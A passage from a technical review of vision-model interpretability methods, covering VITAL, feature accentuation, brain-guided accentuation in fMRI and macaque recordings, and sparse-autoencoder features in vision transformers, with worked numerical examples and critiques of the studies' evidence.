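MACO's low figures are surprising, because in its own evaluation six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the images it made for ResNetV2. The networks and image sizes differed between the two evaluations, so the success of such methods may depend heavily on their settings. VITAL's images are clearly the most recognisable in this comparison, but an image can look like a school bus without showing what the network uses to recognise one.

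This matters especially for classes, because VITAL's basic objective for a class contains only activations from earlier layers, not the class logit. Two classifiers with the same earlier layers but different final weights would get the same picture of a school bus, even if one relied on the wheels and the other on the colour. Weighting by relevance can make the objective depend on the final weights. Matching activations in earlier layers should also raise path similarity in those layers. Because this increase would follow partly from the objective, it would be weaker evidence of normal processing than the same similarity from a method that doesn't optimise for it.

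### VITAL's user study

Görgün and colleagues gave 58 people three tasks. In the first, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well a synthesised image reflected a given class name. In the second, they rated how well a synthesised image reflected the crops that most excite an internal feature. In the third, they described an image in their own words without knowing the class, and a language model measured how close the description was to the class name. VITAL received far more scores of 4 or 5 than the other methods in both rating tasks. In the description task, its median similarity to the correct name was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods.

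The free descriptions are the strongest of these results, because participants were not told what to look for. Rating an image against the crops is a less independent test, since VITAL uses such crops as references and generates images to match their activations. None of the three tasks required participants to predict how a feature would respond to a new photograph, which people in the earlier experiments found difficult. The study therefore shows that people can recognise what is in VITAL's images more easily, but not that they understand the features better. Görgün and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice study modelled on earlier work, and VITAL again did best.

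Averaging over references can make the problem of facets worse. Suppose half the references for a feature show cats and half show cars. A channel for cat heads might peak at 8 in the cats and stay at 0 in the cars, so its average peak is 4. A channel for wheels with the reverse pattern would also average 4. VITAL would then favour an image that activates both channels at half strength, although no reference contains both a cat and a car. Görgün and colleagues also explored choosing references from one cluster, which would avoid the mixture, but the image might still leave out whatever activated the feature in a given photograph.

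## Feature accentuation, which changes the given image to show what the feature responds to

One can edit the photograph being explained instead of synthesising a new picture. A counterfactual image is a version of the given image changed just enough to alter a classifier's output in a chosen way. For example, one could change an iguana photograph until the network labels it "terrapin", then compare the two pictures to see what made the difference.

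### Counterfactual images and their guides

Starting from the photograph and following the gradient of the new class's score fails to make such an image with an ordinary classifier. *Feature Accentuation* describes two ways this happens. If the optimisation can change the image freely, hallucinations spread across it, as in DeepDream. If a penalty keeps every pixel close to its original value, the label changes but the picture looks the same, as with adversarial examples.

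Adversarially trained classifiers avoid both problems. Adversarial training alters the training images to fool the network and teaches it to give the correct label anyway. Tiny changes then lose most of their effect, so raising a class's score takes a change that people can see. But the resulting images explain only the adversarially trained network, so they don't help someone who wants to know why an ordinary classifier mislabelled a photograph.

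*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) extended counterfactual images to any ImageNet classifier by using a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image by removing a little noise at a time. The classifier steers this process towards the new class, while a distance penalty and starting partway through the process preserve most of the original photograph. The method still needs an adversarially robust classifier as a second guide, because otherwise it could make changes with no visible meaning. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) removes the robust classifier. It uses a heatmap method to choose the region to change, and discards part of the classifier's gradient before combining the rest with a diffusion model.

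It is hard to tell which of these methods works best. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) notes that evaluations vary widely and often consist of inspecting a few images or running a small user study. A diffusion model has also learned what a terrapin looks like, so if the edited iguana acquires a patterned shell, the classifier may have needed only a slight change of texture, and the diffusion model may have added the rest. Generator networks created the same ambiguity in feature visualisation.

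### The objective

Hamblin, Fel and colleagues designed feature accentuation to work on ordinary networks without a second model, and for any feature rather than only for classes. In *Feature Accentuation*, they look for the image that maximises

f_v(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − λ ‖f_e(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − f_e(τ(x₀))‖

Here x₀ is the seed image, z stands for the Fourier coefficients of the image being changed, and F⁻¹ turns them back into pixels. τ is a random crop with added noise, and f_e(x) is the vector of activations at an early layer e. The first term is the feature's activation. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the seed image's early activations. The procedure has five steps:

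1. Convert the seed image to Fourier coefficients.
2. Choose 16 random crops. Cut the same crops from the current image and from the seed image, and add the same noise to both.
3. Run the crops through the network, recording the feature's activation for the current image and the early activations for both images.
4. Average the objective over the 16 crops and compute its gradient with respect to the coefficients.
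5. Change the coefficients slightly in that direction and return to step 2.

The main experiments use 100 steps, far fewer than the 2,560 in *Feature Visualization*, because the image only has to change slightly. The steps must also be small, because a learning rate that suits optimisation from noise can move the image so far from the seed in the first few steps that it never returns.

Both images must receive the same crop. Otherwise, the penalty would count the shift between them as a change to the picture.

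Hamblin and colleagues compared three ways of representing the image: pixels, ordinary Fourier coefficients, and MACO, which fixes the strength of every wave. When they optimised the pixels directly, they mostly got adversarial noise. MACO, with the strengths set to those of the seed image, produced visible changes, but the pictures were slightly noisier and had less contrast than with ordinary Fourier coefficients. The researchers suggest that MACO constrains the image too much when the search starts from a photograph.

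### How far the image moves

The penalty is proportional to the distance at the early layer, so a change improves the objective only if it raises the feature's activation by more than λ for each unit of distance. In this invented example, a feature starts at an activation of 5 and gains less from each further unit of distance. The last three columns give the value of the objective.

| Distance at the early layer | Activation | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
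|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 7.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 3.2 | −5.8 |

Among these distances, the best image is at distance 2 when λ is 0.5 and at distance 1 when λ is 2. When λ is 5, the best image is the unchanged seed image.

In real accentuations, the result looks identical to the photograph when λ is above some value, and like an optimisation without any penalty when λ is below a second, lower value. λ controls how strong the accentuation appears only in the "sensitive region" between these values. To locate this region without judging pictures by eye, one can measure the distance at the early layer for an extremely small λ and an extremely large one, then look for a λ that gives a distance in between.

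Hamblin and colleagues did this for 50 random photographs in InceptionV1 and VGG11, accentuating each towards the class with the second-highest logit. The sensitive region differed between the two networks but varied much less between photographs, so a user can choose λ once for a network and layer and reuse it for later images. Choosing a value within the region still takes judgement. For some comparisons, Hamblin and colleagues tried six values and kept the most natural-looking picture, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

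Including small crops makes the result sharper because the method in effect zooms in and edits details, but using only small crops produces tiny copies of the feature all over the image. Mixing the full range of sizes in every step balances the two effects. In one experiment, the crops ranged from 5% to 99% of the image's dimensions, but for units at a single position the researchers set the minimum at 60%. Noise is optional. A moderate amount tends to concentrate the changes in fewer places, while a large amount makes the penalty dominate, and the picture stops changing.

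### Why the penalty isn't on pixels

Many image-editing methods penalise the pixel distance between the original and edited images. When Hamblin and colleagues tried this, faint patterns appeared across the whole picture, including the background. They use stripes as an example to explain the problem.

Suppose one row of four pixels has a brightness of 100 throughout, a second has 104 throughout, and a third alternates between 100 and 104. The Euclidean distance between the two plain rows is √(4 × 4²) = 8, and the distance from the striped row to either plain row is √(2 × 4²), or about 5.7. By this measure, the striped row is closer to each plain row than the plain rows are to each other, even though a person would see the plain rows as alike and the striped row as different.

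A typical early filter groups the rows as a person would. With weights of 1 and −1 on neighbouring pixels, it gives 0 on both plain rows and either 4 or −4 at every position on the striped one. Faint patterns therefore incur a small pixel penalty but a large penalty on early activations. With the early-layer penalty, most changes fell on the relevant objects, and the changes in the background were smooth.

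A late layer works badly for a different reason. Many changes of position and detail barely affect its activations, so the penalty does little to prevent them. The results resemble the distorted pictures that feature inversion recovers from late layers. The researchers used an early layer, mixed3a, in InceptionV1. In AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18, they used the layer closest to a quarter of the network's depth.

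The penalty doesn't rule out adversarial changes. A pattern that barely moves the early activations, but that later layers amplify, would still be cheap.

### The school bus on the iguana

When accentuation changes part of a photograph, the feature was not necessarily present there beforehand. Hamblin and colleagues show this by accentuating the iguana photograph towards the class logits that it inhibited most, such as "school bus". The optimisation changed the picture substantially, although the network had detected nothing like a school bus in the original.

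It is just as easy to make the opposite error and take a lack of change to mean that the feature is absent. Accentuation doesn't change an image that already shows the feature as fully as possible, because that image is at a local maximum. The saturated feature from the discussion of gradients behaves this way. The change can therefore be zero where the feature is fully present, even though it can be large where the feature is absent.

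Their remedy is to show the accentuated image through a mask that is opaque only where an attribution map says the feature responded in the original photograph. An ordinary heatmap won't do, because its colours usually run from the lowest to the highest score in that one image. Even the iguana's map for "school bus" has a highest score, and it would appear as bright as a real bus in another picture. The researchers instead compute maps for a large set of natural images and pool all the scores. If P₁ and P₂ are the pooled scores at two percentiles that the user chooses, a region with score u gets the opacity

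m(u) = 0 if u ≤ P₁

m(u) = (u − P₁) / (P₂ − P₁) if P₁ < u < P₂

m(u) = 1 if u ≥ P₂

Suppose the user chooses the 80th and 99th percentiles, and the pooled scores at those percentiles are 2 and 10 for both features in the table. All the scores in this example are invented.

| Region | Score | Opacity within its own map | Opacity across images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iguana, weakest region for "school bus" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
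| Iguana, strongest region for "school bus" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picture full of bananas, weakest region for "banana" | 8 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Picture full of bananas, strongest region for "banana" | 12 | 1 | 1 |

Normalising across images hides the invented bus completely and keeps the bananas visible throughout. It also makes an unchanged region easier to interpret. If the region is visible, the feature was probably already fully expressed there, and if it is hidden, the feature responded little or not at all.

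The mask's accuracy depends on the map it is made from. For class logits the researchers used Grad-CAM, and for channels they enlarged the channel's own activation map, which can put a response over pixels that didn't produce it. The mask also depends on the choice of images. Suppose 1,000 images give 49 scores each, and only five of them contain the feature, in ten regions each, so the feature accounts for 50 of the 49,000 scores. The 99th percentile is about the 490th highest score, so it falls among weak background responses, and the mask would show many of these at full opacity.

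### Raising a response and explaining it

Feature accentuation is meant to show what the feature responds to in the photograph, but an altered image that would produce a stronger response doesn't necessarily show what caused the original one. Even a perfect mask doesn't solve this, because it only restricts where the viewer looks.

In the invented layer with channels for scales and green, the activations at top left were 3 and 1. The feature along v = (0.6, 0.8) had a response of 2.6 there, and scales supplied 1.8 of it. Suppose the penalty measures distance in these two channels. Moving along v then raises the response most for a given penalty. A step of length 2 raises scales by 1.2 to 4.2, and green by 1.6 to 2.6. A viewer would see the iguana become greener and might conclude that colour mattered most, although scales supplied more than two thirds of the original response.

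At top right, the scales activation was 0 and the green activation was 2, so green alone caused the response. The same step still adds 1.2 to the scales activation there. If a feature is a plain weighted sum, accentuation makes the same change at both positions, whatever caused the response.

Different photographs give different accentuations because real networks are nonlinear. A ReLU passes no gradient through an inactive unit, so the optimisation begins with units that the photograph has already activated. This favours strengthening what is already in the photograph, but the school bus shows that the optimisation can still add new content.

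Editing the image to lower the response would come closer to testing what causes it. In the example, a channel can't fall below zero and the top right has no scales to remove, so the response there can fall only if green does. But an edit can also lower a response by adding something that inhibits the feature. Changing one property at a time is a more direct test. One could turn the iguana's skin grey without altering its texture, then smooth the texture without altering its colour, and measure the "terrapin" logit each time.

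Hamblin and colleagues use accentuation to interpret several misclassifications. InceptionV1 classified a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, and the accentuated image suggests that it mistook a wrinkled curtain for the truck's side. In an archery photograph classified as a chainsaw, the model seems to have taken the arrows' orange tips for the handle and their grey shafts for the blade. These explanations could be tested by removing the wrinkles or recolouring the tips and checking whether the mistaken class's logit falls, but the researchers don't report doing this, so the explanations remain hypotheses.

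They acknowledge that realistic images don't guarantee good explanations, and that exposing a spurious feature may require an image far from the original, which the penalty discourages.

### Pathways found in other images

Geirhos and colleagues had found that networks process ordinary feature visualisations abnormally, so Hamblin and colleagues applied the same kind of test to accentuated images. The test measures path similarity, the correlation between two images' activations at each layer. They used all 1,751 validation photographs from 50 random ImageNet classes that InceptionV1 classified correctly. They accentuated each photograph towards its own class with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, then compared the results with the other photographs of that class. They excluded the photograph each accentuated image was made from, since the two would be similar anyway.

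Accentuated images, unlike ordinary feature visualisations, correlated more strongly on average with photographs of their class than those photographs did with each other. The researchers call these accentuated images "super-natural".

High similarity in early layers is expected, because each accentuated image starts as a photograph of the class and the penalty keeps its early activations close to that photograph's. The scores in later layers are more informative. A very strong penalty gave worse scores there than a moderate one, so changing the image did make it more typical of its class. The choice of early layer for the penalty had only a small effect, with the earliest and latest layers tested doing slightly worse.

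An accentuated image that is more typical of its class than a real photograph isn't obviously a better explanation of that photograph. Suppose two photographs of a class have the activations (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), where the first number represents something the whole class shares and the others represent details specific to each photograph. Their cosine similarity is 0.5. If accentuation doubles the shared part of the first photograph, its activations become (2, 1, 0). Its similarity to the second photograph rises to 0.63, which makes it more typical of the class, but its similarity to the original falls from 1 to 0.95, so it represents that photograph slightly less faithfully.

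The researchers observed this trade-off. Similarity to the seed image rose with λ, and they remark that an accentuated image can score well without following its seed closely, by using pathways found in other images of the class. Those pathways are natural, which answers the objection that the network processes the picture abnormally, but they may not be the ones that produced the response to the seed image. For example, if the network recognised a dog by its fur, accentuation could make the snout more prominent, because many other dogs activate the class through their snouts.

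The test also used the easiest cases, in which the network was right and the accentuation strengthened the correct class. People more often need explanations for a mistaken class or an internal feature, and the high similarity in the easy cases may not hold for those.

### Accentuation in a randomised network

Hamblin and colleagues also ran the cascading randomisation test, which randomises layers in turn, starting with the one nearest the output. They accentuated the original study's photograph of a junco towards the four classes with the highest logits, all of them birds. In the trained network, each accentuation changed the picture towards the chosen bird. As they randomised more layers, accentuation changed the picture towards seemingly arbitrary targets, and eventually it no longer changed the picture.

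The accentuations therefore depend on the learned weights, as they should, although the evidence is a visual comparison on one photograph. The unchanged pictures are weaker evidence than the altered ones, because the researchers kept λ at 0.1 throughout and observed that the penalty came to dominate. If randomisation made the logits less sensitive to the image, the same λ could be large enough to prevent any change, as λ = 5 was in the table above. Rescaling λ for each randomised network would show what the accentuations look like when the penalty doesn't suppress them.

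### The human study on 50 units

Accentuated images may still help people predict how a feature will respond, even if the images don't reliably show what causes its responses. Hamblin and colleagues tested this on 50 randomly chosen units in a later layer of InceptionV1, focusing on responses that a unit's strongest example doesn't explain well.

For each unit, they recorded the activation at every position in 50,000 photographs and used the crop with the highest activation as the dataset example. From the crops with the 1,000 highest activations, they chose the one whose activations across the whole layer were least similar to that example's. This crop was the target to explain, and the accentuation started from it.

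Participants had to choose which of two other crops activated the unit more. The two crops' layer activations were about equally similar to the target's, but one crop activated the unit strongly and the other not at all. Participants saw the accentuation, the dataset example or no explanation. The last column of the table counts the units for which each type of explanation gave the highest accuracy.

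| Explanation | Accuracy | Standard error | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 5.05 | 17 units |
| Dataset example | 55.9% | 5.04 | 14 units |
| Accentuation | 58.4% | 4.98 | 22 units |

The paper reports better extrapolation with accentuations, with p = .021 in a two-sample t-test. The standard errors don't fit that claim, because they describe the uncertainty for one typical unit rather than for an average over 50 units. They match the formula for a single yes-or-no question, √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of people who answer and p is the share who are right. With 58.4% and 98 people, this gives 4.98 percentage points, which is the reported figure, and the other two rows also match.

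If they did describe the averages, no comparison would be significant. Accentuation's lead of 8.1 points over no explanation would be only 1.1 times its standard error, and its lead of 2.5 points over dataset examples could easily be due to chance. The p-value must come from a different calculation, but the paper doesn't state which groups it compares or whether it treats people or units as the sample.

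The test may compare accentuation with dataset examples across people. If each person judged all 50 units, chance alone would make individual scores vary by about 7 points, and a 2.5-point gap between groups of this size would give a p-value near the reported one. That result would apply only to these 50 units. Alternatively, the test may compare accentuation with no explanation across units, which would give the reported p-value if accuracy varied by about 17 points from unit to unit. That result would support accentuation for other units in the layer but wouldn't show that it works better than a dataset example.

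The number of participants is unclear too. The paper gives a total of 298, but its groups of 98, 97 and 98 add up to 293.

Even on the favourable reading, the benefit is small. Participants who saw accentuations were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison put dataset examples at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose targets unlike the single example that participants saw. That choice suits the purpose of explaining atypical responses, but a fairer comparison would use a strongly activating photograph that resembles the target. The published procedure doesn't mention the opacity mask, so the study doesn't show whether the mask prevents people from seeing, for example, a school bus in a picture of an iguana.

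### Accentuating a predicted brain response

The objective works with any direction v in a network's activations, including one fitted to data from outside the network. Neuroscientists often predict brain activity with an encoding model, a weighted sum of a network's activations fitted to measured responses. The weights form a direction, so one can accentuate a photograph to increase the predicted response of a neuron or brain region.

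Prince, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting distributed population codes with feature-accentuated visual encoding models*, applied feature accentuation to voxels, the small volumes of brain tissue that an fMRI scanner measures. In everyday pictures of people, they attributed the responses of face-selective voxels to the people and those of scene-selective voxels to the surroundings. Unlike an ordinary experiment, which shows which pictures activate a brain region, this analysis is used to find what in a single picture activated each of two regions.

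In *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation*, Prince, Park and colleagues (2024) fitted models of the face area FFA and the scene areas PPA and RSC, using 500 training images per person. The model weights for each area formed a direction in a 4,096-number layer of AlexNet. Accentuating a photograph of several people in a room along the FFA direction exaggerated the faces and hardly changed the background, while the PPA direction made the people disappear and the walls more prominent.

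The missing people are another reason to read an accentuation with caution. Their removal shows that the model predicts a stronger PPA response without them, but not what in the original photograph produced PPA's existing response.

The researchers also reversed the sign of the objective to lower a brain region's predicted response. Across 50 photographs, images made to raise or lower one person's predicted responses had the same effect in a model of a second person's brain. Separating the two scene areas, PPA and RSC, was harder because their directions were nearly parallel, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.82 in the two people. Accentuating towards the difference between the directions raised the predicted response of PPA and lowered that of RSC, but only slightly on average.

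All these responses were predictions, and the researchers say the critical next step is to show the images to people in a scanner. A related method, BrainDiVE, has passed such a test, in which images that a diffusion model made for particular brain regions activated those regions in 12 new participants, according to the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2*. But the diffusion model adds realistic content of its own, and BrainDiVE doesn't edit a given photograph to explain the response to it.

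### Recording neurons' responses to accentuated images

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, recorded how neurons in macaques responded to accentuated images. The neurons were in face-selective parts of the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing. The researchers fitted encoding models to the neurons' responses to 800 photographs, using either a standard ResNet-50 or an adversarially trained one. The two kinds of model predicted responses to other photographs about equally well.

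For the five most reliable recording sites, the researchers chose 10 seed photographs and made 11 versions of each, with predicted responses ranging in steps from below to above the original's. They showed these images to the monkey the next day. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and recorded responses.

| Animal | Adversarially trained network | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
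| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The researchers also made images for which one network predicted a strong response and the other predicted suppression. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' actual responses. Its accentuations seemed to emphasise the contours of faces, while those from the standard network altered textures such as hair and fur.

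Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger version of the experiment with five macaques, ten networks and neurons in three visual areas. Except for AlexNet, the networks predicted responses to photographs about equally well, but their accentuated images differed greatly. Images from adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers again controlled the neurons best, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites.

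These experiments test the encoding model more than they test accentuation. When the feature belongs to the network, its activation for the accentuated image can be computed directly, without a recording. When the target is a neuron, the image shows what the model relies on, and a recording is needed to check whether the neuron relies on it too. If the standard ResNet-50 uses fur to predict a neuron that responds to the shape of a face, an accentuation full of fur explains the model correctly but not the neuron.

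Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how a model that accurately predicts a neuron's responses can still be poor at controlling them. Photographs vary a lot in their broad patterns and little in their finest detail, so errors in the weights on fine detail barely affect predictions. Suppose the broad part of an image has a standard deviation of 10 across photographs, and the fine part has one of 0.1. A neuron responds only to the broad part, with weights (1, 0), but the fitted model has weights (1, 3). On photographs, the correlation between the model's predictions and the neuron's responses is above 0.999. But accentuation moves the image along (1, 3), which mostly changes fine detail, so the neuron's response rises by only 1 when the model predicts a rise of 10.

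Wang and colleagues set out to explain why some models can't control neurons with their own images but can predict which images from other models will. The example also fits this finding, because the faulty weight makes no difference if another model's image changes only the broad part. So accurate predictions on photographs don't make a model's accentuations trustworthy.

Other work also supports adversarial training. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to design changes to photographs that modulate groups of IT neurons. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports the same contrast between robust and standard networks using human fMRI data. Accentuation was designed to remove the need for robust networks, and it does so when the goal is to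 explain an ordinary network. The choice of network seems to matter more than the choice of penalty when the goal is to explain a brain.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that such control can arise from a partial match between network and brain. They synthesised 1,008 images, each of which made two of four adversarially trained classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The classifiers predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be near 50% because one of the two classifiers was wrong on every image, although one of the four could still have done much better than the rest. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, are more informative. These classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average,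 while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A network can therefore share enough with the visual system to control neurons using images close to ten seed photographs and still categorise unfamiliar images differently from people.

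## Sparse features in vision transformers and what their heatmaps leave unclear, from 2024

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so CRAFT finds directions instead, but it needs a new factorisation for every class. From 2024, researchers increasingly used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn one large set of directions from activations across a whole dataset. An SAE approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of these directions, and each direction is a candidate feature.

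### Decomposing one activation vector

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a list of strengths c with one entry per feature, and a decoder, which turns the strengths into an approximation x̃. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, give the equations for the TopK version:

c = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̃ = W_dec c + b

The vector b starts as the average activation. Each row of weights in W_enc gives one feature's preliminary strength. TopK keeps the k strengths with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̃ is b plus the k remaining directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts the weights to make ‖x − x̃‖² small. Other versions replace TopK with a penalty on the total strength.

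In the earlier two-channel layer, "cat" lies along (0.6, 0.8) and "car" along (0.8, −0.6). Suppose b is (1, 1) and the SAE has a third feature, "grass", along (0, 1). The encoder uses the same weights as the decoder, and k is 1.

| Contents | x | x − b | Cat | Car | Grass | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (4, 5) | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 4 | Cat, 5 |
| Car | (5, −2) | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 | −3 | Car, 5 |

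Channel 1 rises for both the cat and the car, but the SAE assigns them to separate features. The 4 for grass in the first row is interference from the cat, and TopK removes it. The decoder still reproduces x exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (4, 5).

TopK can also remove something that is present. If x contained a cat at strength 5 and grass at strength 2, x − b would be (3, 6), and the preliminary strengths would be 6.6 for cat and 6 for grass. The SAE would then keep the cat at 6.6 and set the grass to 0. Real SAEs learn separate encoder weights and keep more features, which makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

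Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. Each DINOv2 token has 768 numbers, and the SAE describes it with about eight active features. These descriptions account for more than 88% of the variance in the activations. The SAE's training does not reward features that a person could name or that the network uses in its predictions. Chatzoudis and colleagues point out that features important for reconstruction need not be useful for classification.

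### The missing curve detectors

An early application of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to vision used InceptionV1, because researchers had already studied its curve detectors closely. Each detector responds to curves at a particular orientation, but the known detectors left some orientations uncovered. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers and measured the features' responses to synthetic curves of many orientations and radii. Some features matched known detectors, while others responded to orientations that no known detector covered.

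Another unit responded to curves at two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an error and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the third feature fell, and those of the other two rose.

This supports the idea that the unit combined two features. It also shows that the features an SAE finds depend on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents the results as examples and doesn't systematically test how often SAEs improve on units. The SAE for the curve layer covered only one group of the layer's channels, and in a later experiment on the whole layer, many features were spread across several groups.

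### Showing one sparse feature in one photograph

Researchers show a feature in a photograph by running the network up to the chosen layer, encoding each patch token, and plotting the feature's strength at each patch as a heatmap. For DINOv2 in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, the heatmap has 16×16 cells. Researchers usually put it beside the feature's top-activating examples from a dataset, each overlaid with its own heatmap.

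The heatmap often looks cleaner than a unit's activation map because TopK sets most values to zero. But the property may still be present where a cell is empty, as with the lost grass in the example. The heatmap is still an activation map, so it shows which tokens carry the feature but not which pixels activated it.

Some features have no patch heatmap. *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes hundreds that are active only on register tokens, which are extra vectors that don't correspond to any part of the image. These features seem to encode properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur or lighting. Features from an SAE trained only on the [CLS] token have no patch heatmap either. For such cases, *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) adapts Grad-CAM to explain an SAE feature instead of a class. In a photograph of a golf ball, the maps for four features marked the ball, its surface texture and parts of the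 club.

The examples beside the heatmap can mislead by showing only the strongest responses. Gorton therefore divided each feature's range into ten equal intervals and sampled images from all of them. Even the strongest examples may show different things. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, selected eight features of an aircraft classifier partly because they looked interpretable. For four of them, the 50 strongest patches showed more than one part of the aircraft. One of these features responded mostly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and only on Boeing 737s. The SAE reproduced 99.8% of the variance in the activations, so accurate reconstruction didn't guarantee features with a single meaning.

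### Different properties on the same patches

If separate features encode the colour, texture and spots of a bird's wing, their heatmaps can mark the same image patches. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two features with nearly identical heatmaps and top-activating examples, although one relates to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density. A finer patch grid wouldn't separate them, because both properties belong to the same part of the bird.

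To measure how much the usual display reveals, they asked GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, to predict which of two new images activates a feature more. They tested 1,000 features per setting, with five image pairs per feature. The images in each pair were similar overall but differed strongly in the feature's activation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for features of the vision transformer DINOv3; guessing would give 50%. NABirds and CUB contain photographs of bird species.

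| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Strongest examples with heatmaps | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Strongest and weakest examples | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

The same model wrote the descriptions from the strongest examples and evidently lost some information in doing so. Adding images with low activations helped more than replacing the descriptions with pictures. If a feature responds strongly to spotted wings and weakly to plain ones of the same colour, colour is unlikely to explain the response. But weak examples can't separate properties that appear and disappear together. For one bird feature, the strong and weak examples suggested pale tail feathers, but they also fitted the tail's pose, its prominence or the bird being in flight.

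These figures describe a model's performance, and people might do better or worse. The selection of features also matters, because Gu and colleagues excluded those that were active on more than 0.1% of images or had more than 20% of their activation on the background. The second rule would remove features whose heatmaps mislead in another way, by marking the background when the feature depends on the object.

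### Features that are active where the object is not

*Into the Rabbit Hull* describes "Elsewhere" features, which were active on many patches around an animal but not on the animal itself, and stopped being active when the animal was removed from the image. Fel and colleagues found them while looking for the features that matter most to a linear classifier trained on DINOv2's activations. They scored each feature by its average strength times the dot product of its direction with the class weights. An "Elsewhere" feature was among the top three for several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat.

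The activation heatmap for the "rabbit" feature left the animal blank, but maps made with RISE's random masks marked it. The researchers used RISE to check what the feature depends on, running the network 8,000 times for each explanation. Someone who saw only the activation heatmap would probably conclude that the network recognises rabbits by their surroundings.

An activation heatmap and an occlusion test can highlight different parts of an image. Suppose a 16×16 grid has 56 patches showing a rabbit and 200 showing grass. The feature has a strength of 4 on each grass patch and 0 on each rabbit patch, for a total of 800. If covering the rabbit reduces the strength to 0 on every patch, the total falls by 800. If covering 56 grass patches reduces it to 0 only on those patches, the total falls by 224. The heatmap marks the grass even though the occlusion test identifies the rabbit as the cause.

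Attention carries information about the rabbit to the background tokens. The classifier uses the average of the patch tokens together with the [CLS] token, so evidence for "rabbit" raises the score even when it is in the token for a patch of grass. Fel and colleagues suggest that this also helps the network when something hides part of the object.

The paper interprets the "Elsewhere" feature as a logical statement that the object exists, but not here. The masking test shows that the feature depends on the animal, which supports the first half of that statement. It doesn't establish that the network computes a negation, because the SAE allows only a few active features on each token, and features for the animal could displace the "Elsewhere" feature where the animal appears. The paper gives examples of the pattern but doesn't count how many of the 32,000 features follow it. Still, the examples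 show that an SAE heatmap can't replace a test of which pixels the feature depends on.

### Measuring whether the features are interpretable

Even if we knew which pixels caused a response, the feature might not correspond to anything a person could name. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) measure this with a monosemanticity score. They average the similarity of every pair of images in a large set, giving more weight to pairs that strongly activate the feature. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a high score means the images that activate the feature resemble each other.

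But if all the images show spotted birds in flight, the score will be high whether the feature responds to the spots or the pose. A feature for the colour red might score poorly because red cars, birds and flowers otherwise have little in common.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, instead test whether a description of a feature predicts its activations. They adapted the test, called autointerpretability, from research on language models:

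1. Train an SAE on patch tokens and find the ten images that activate a feature most.
2. Divide the images into a 4×4 grid and have LLaVA, a model that handles images and text, caption each cell.
3. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of the images, and ask it what the feature responds to.
4. Give it the captions for the other five images and for five random ones, and ask it to predict each cell's activation from its own explanation.
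5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

They applied this to all 27 combinations of three SAE types, three vision networks and three datasets. Each range in the table covers the nine combinations for one SAE type. Matching-pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time, each time fitting what the previous features left unexplained.

| SAE type | Share of features active | Variance reproduced | Autointerpretability | Monosemanticity |
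|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 | 0.003–0.106 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 | 0.002–0.058 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 | 0.0004–0.015 |

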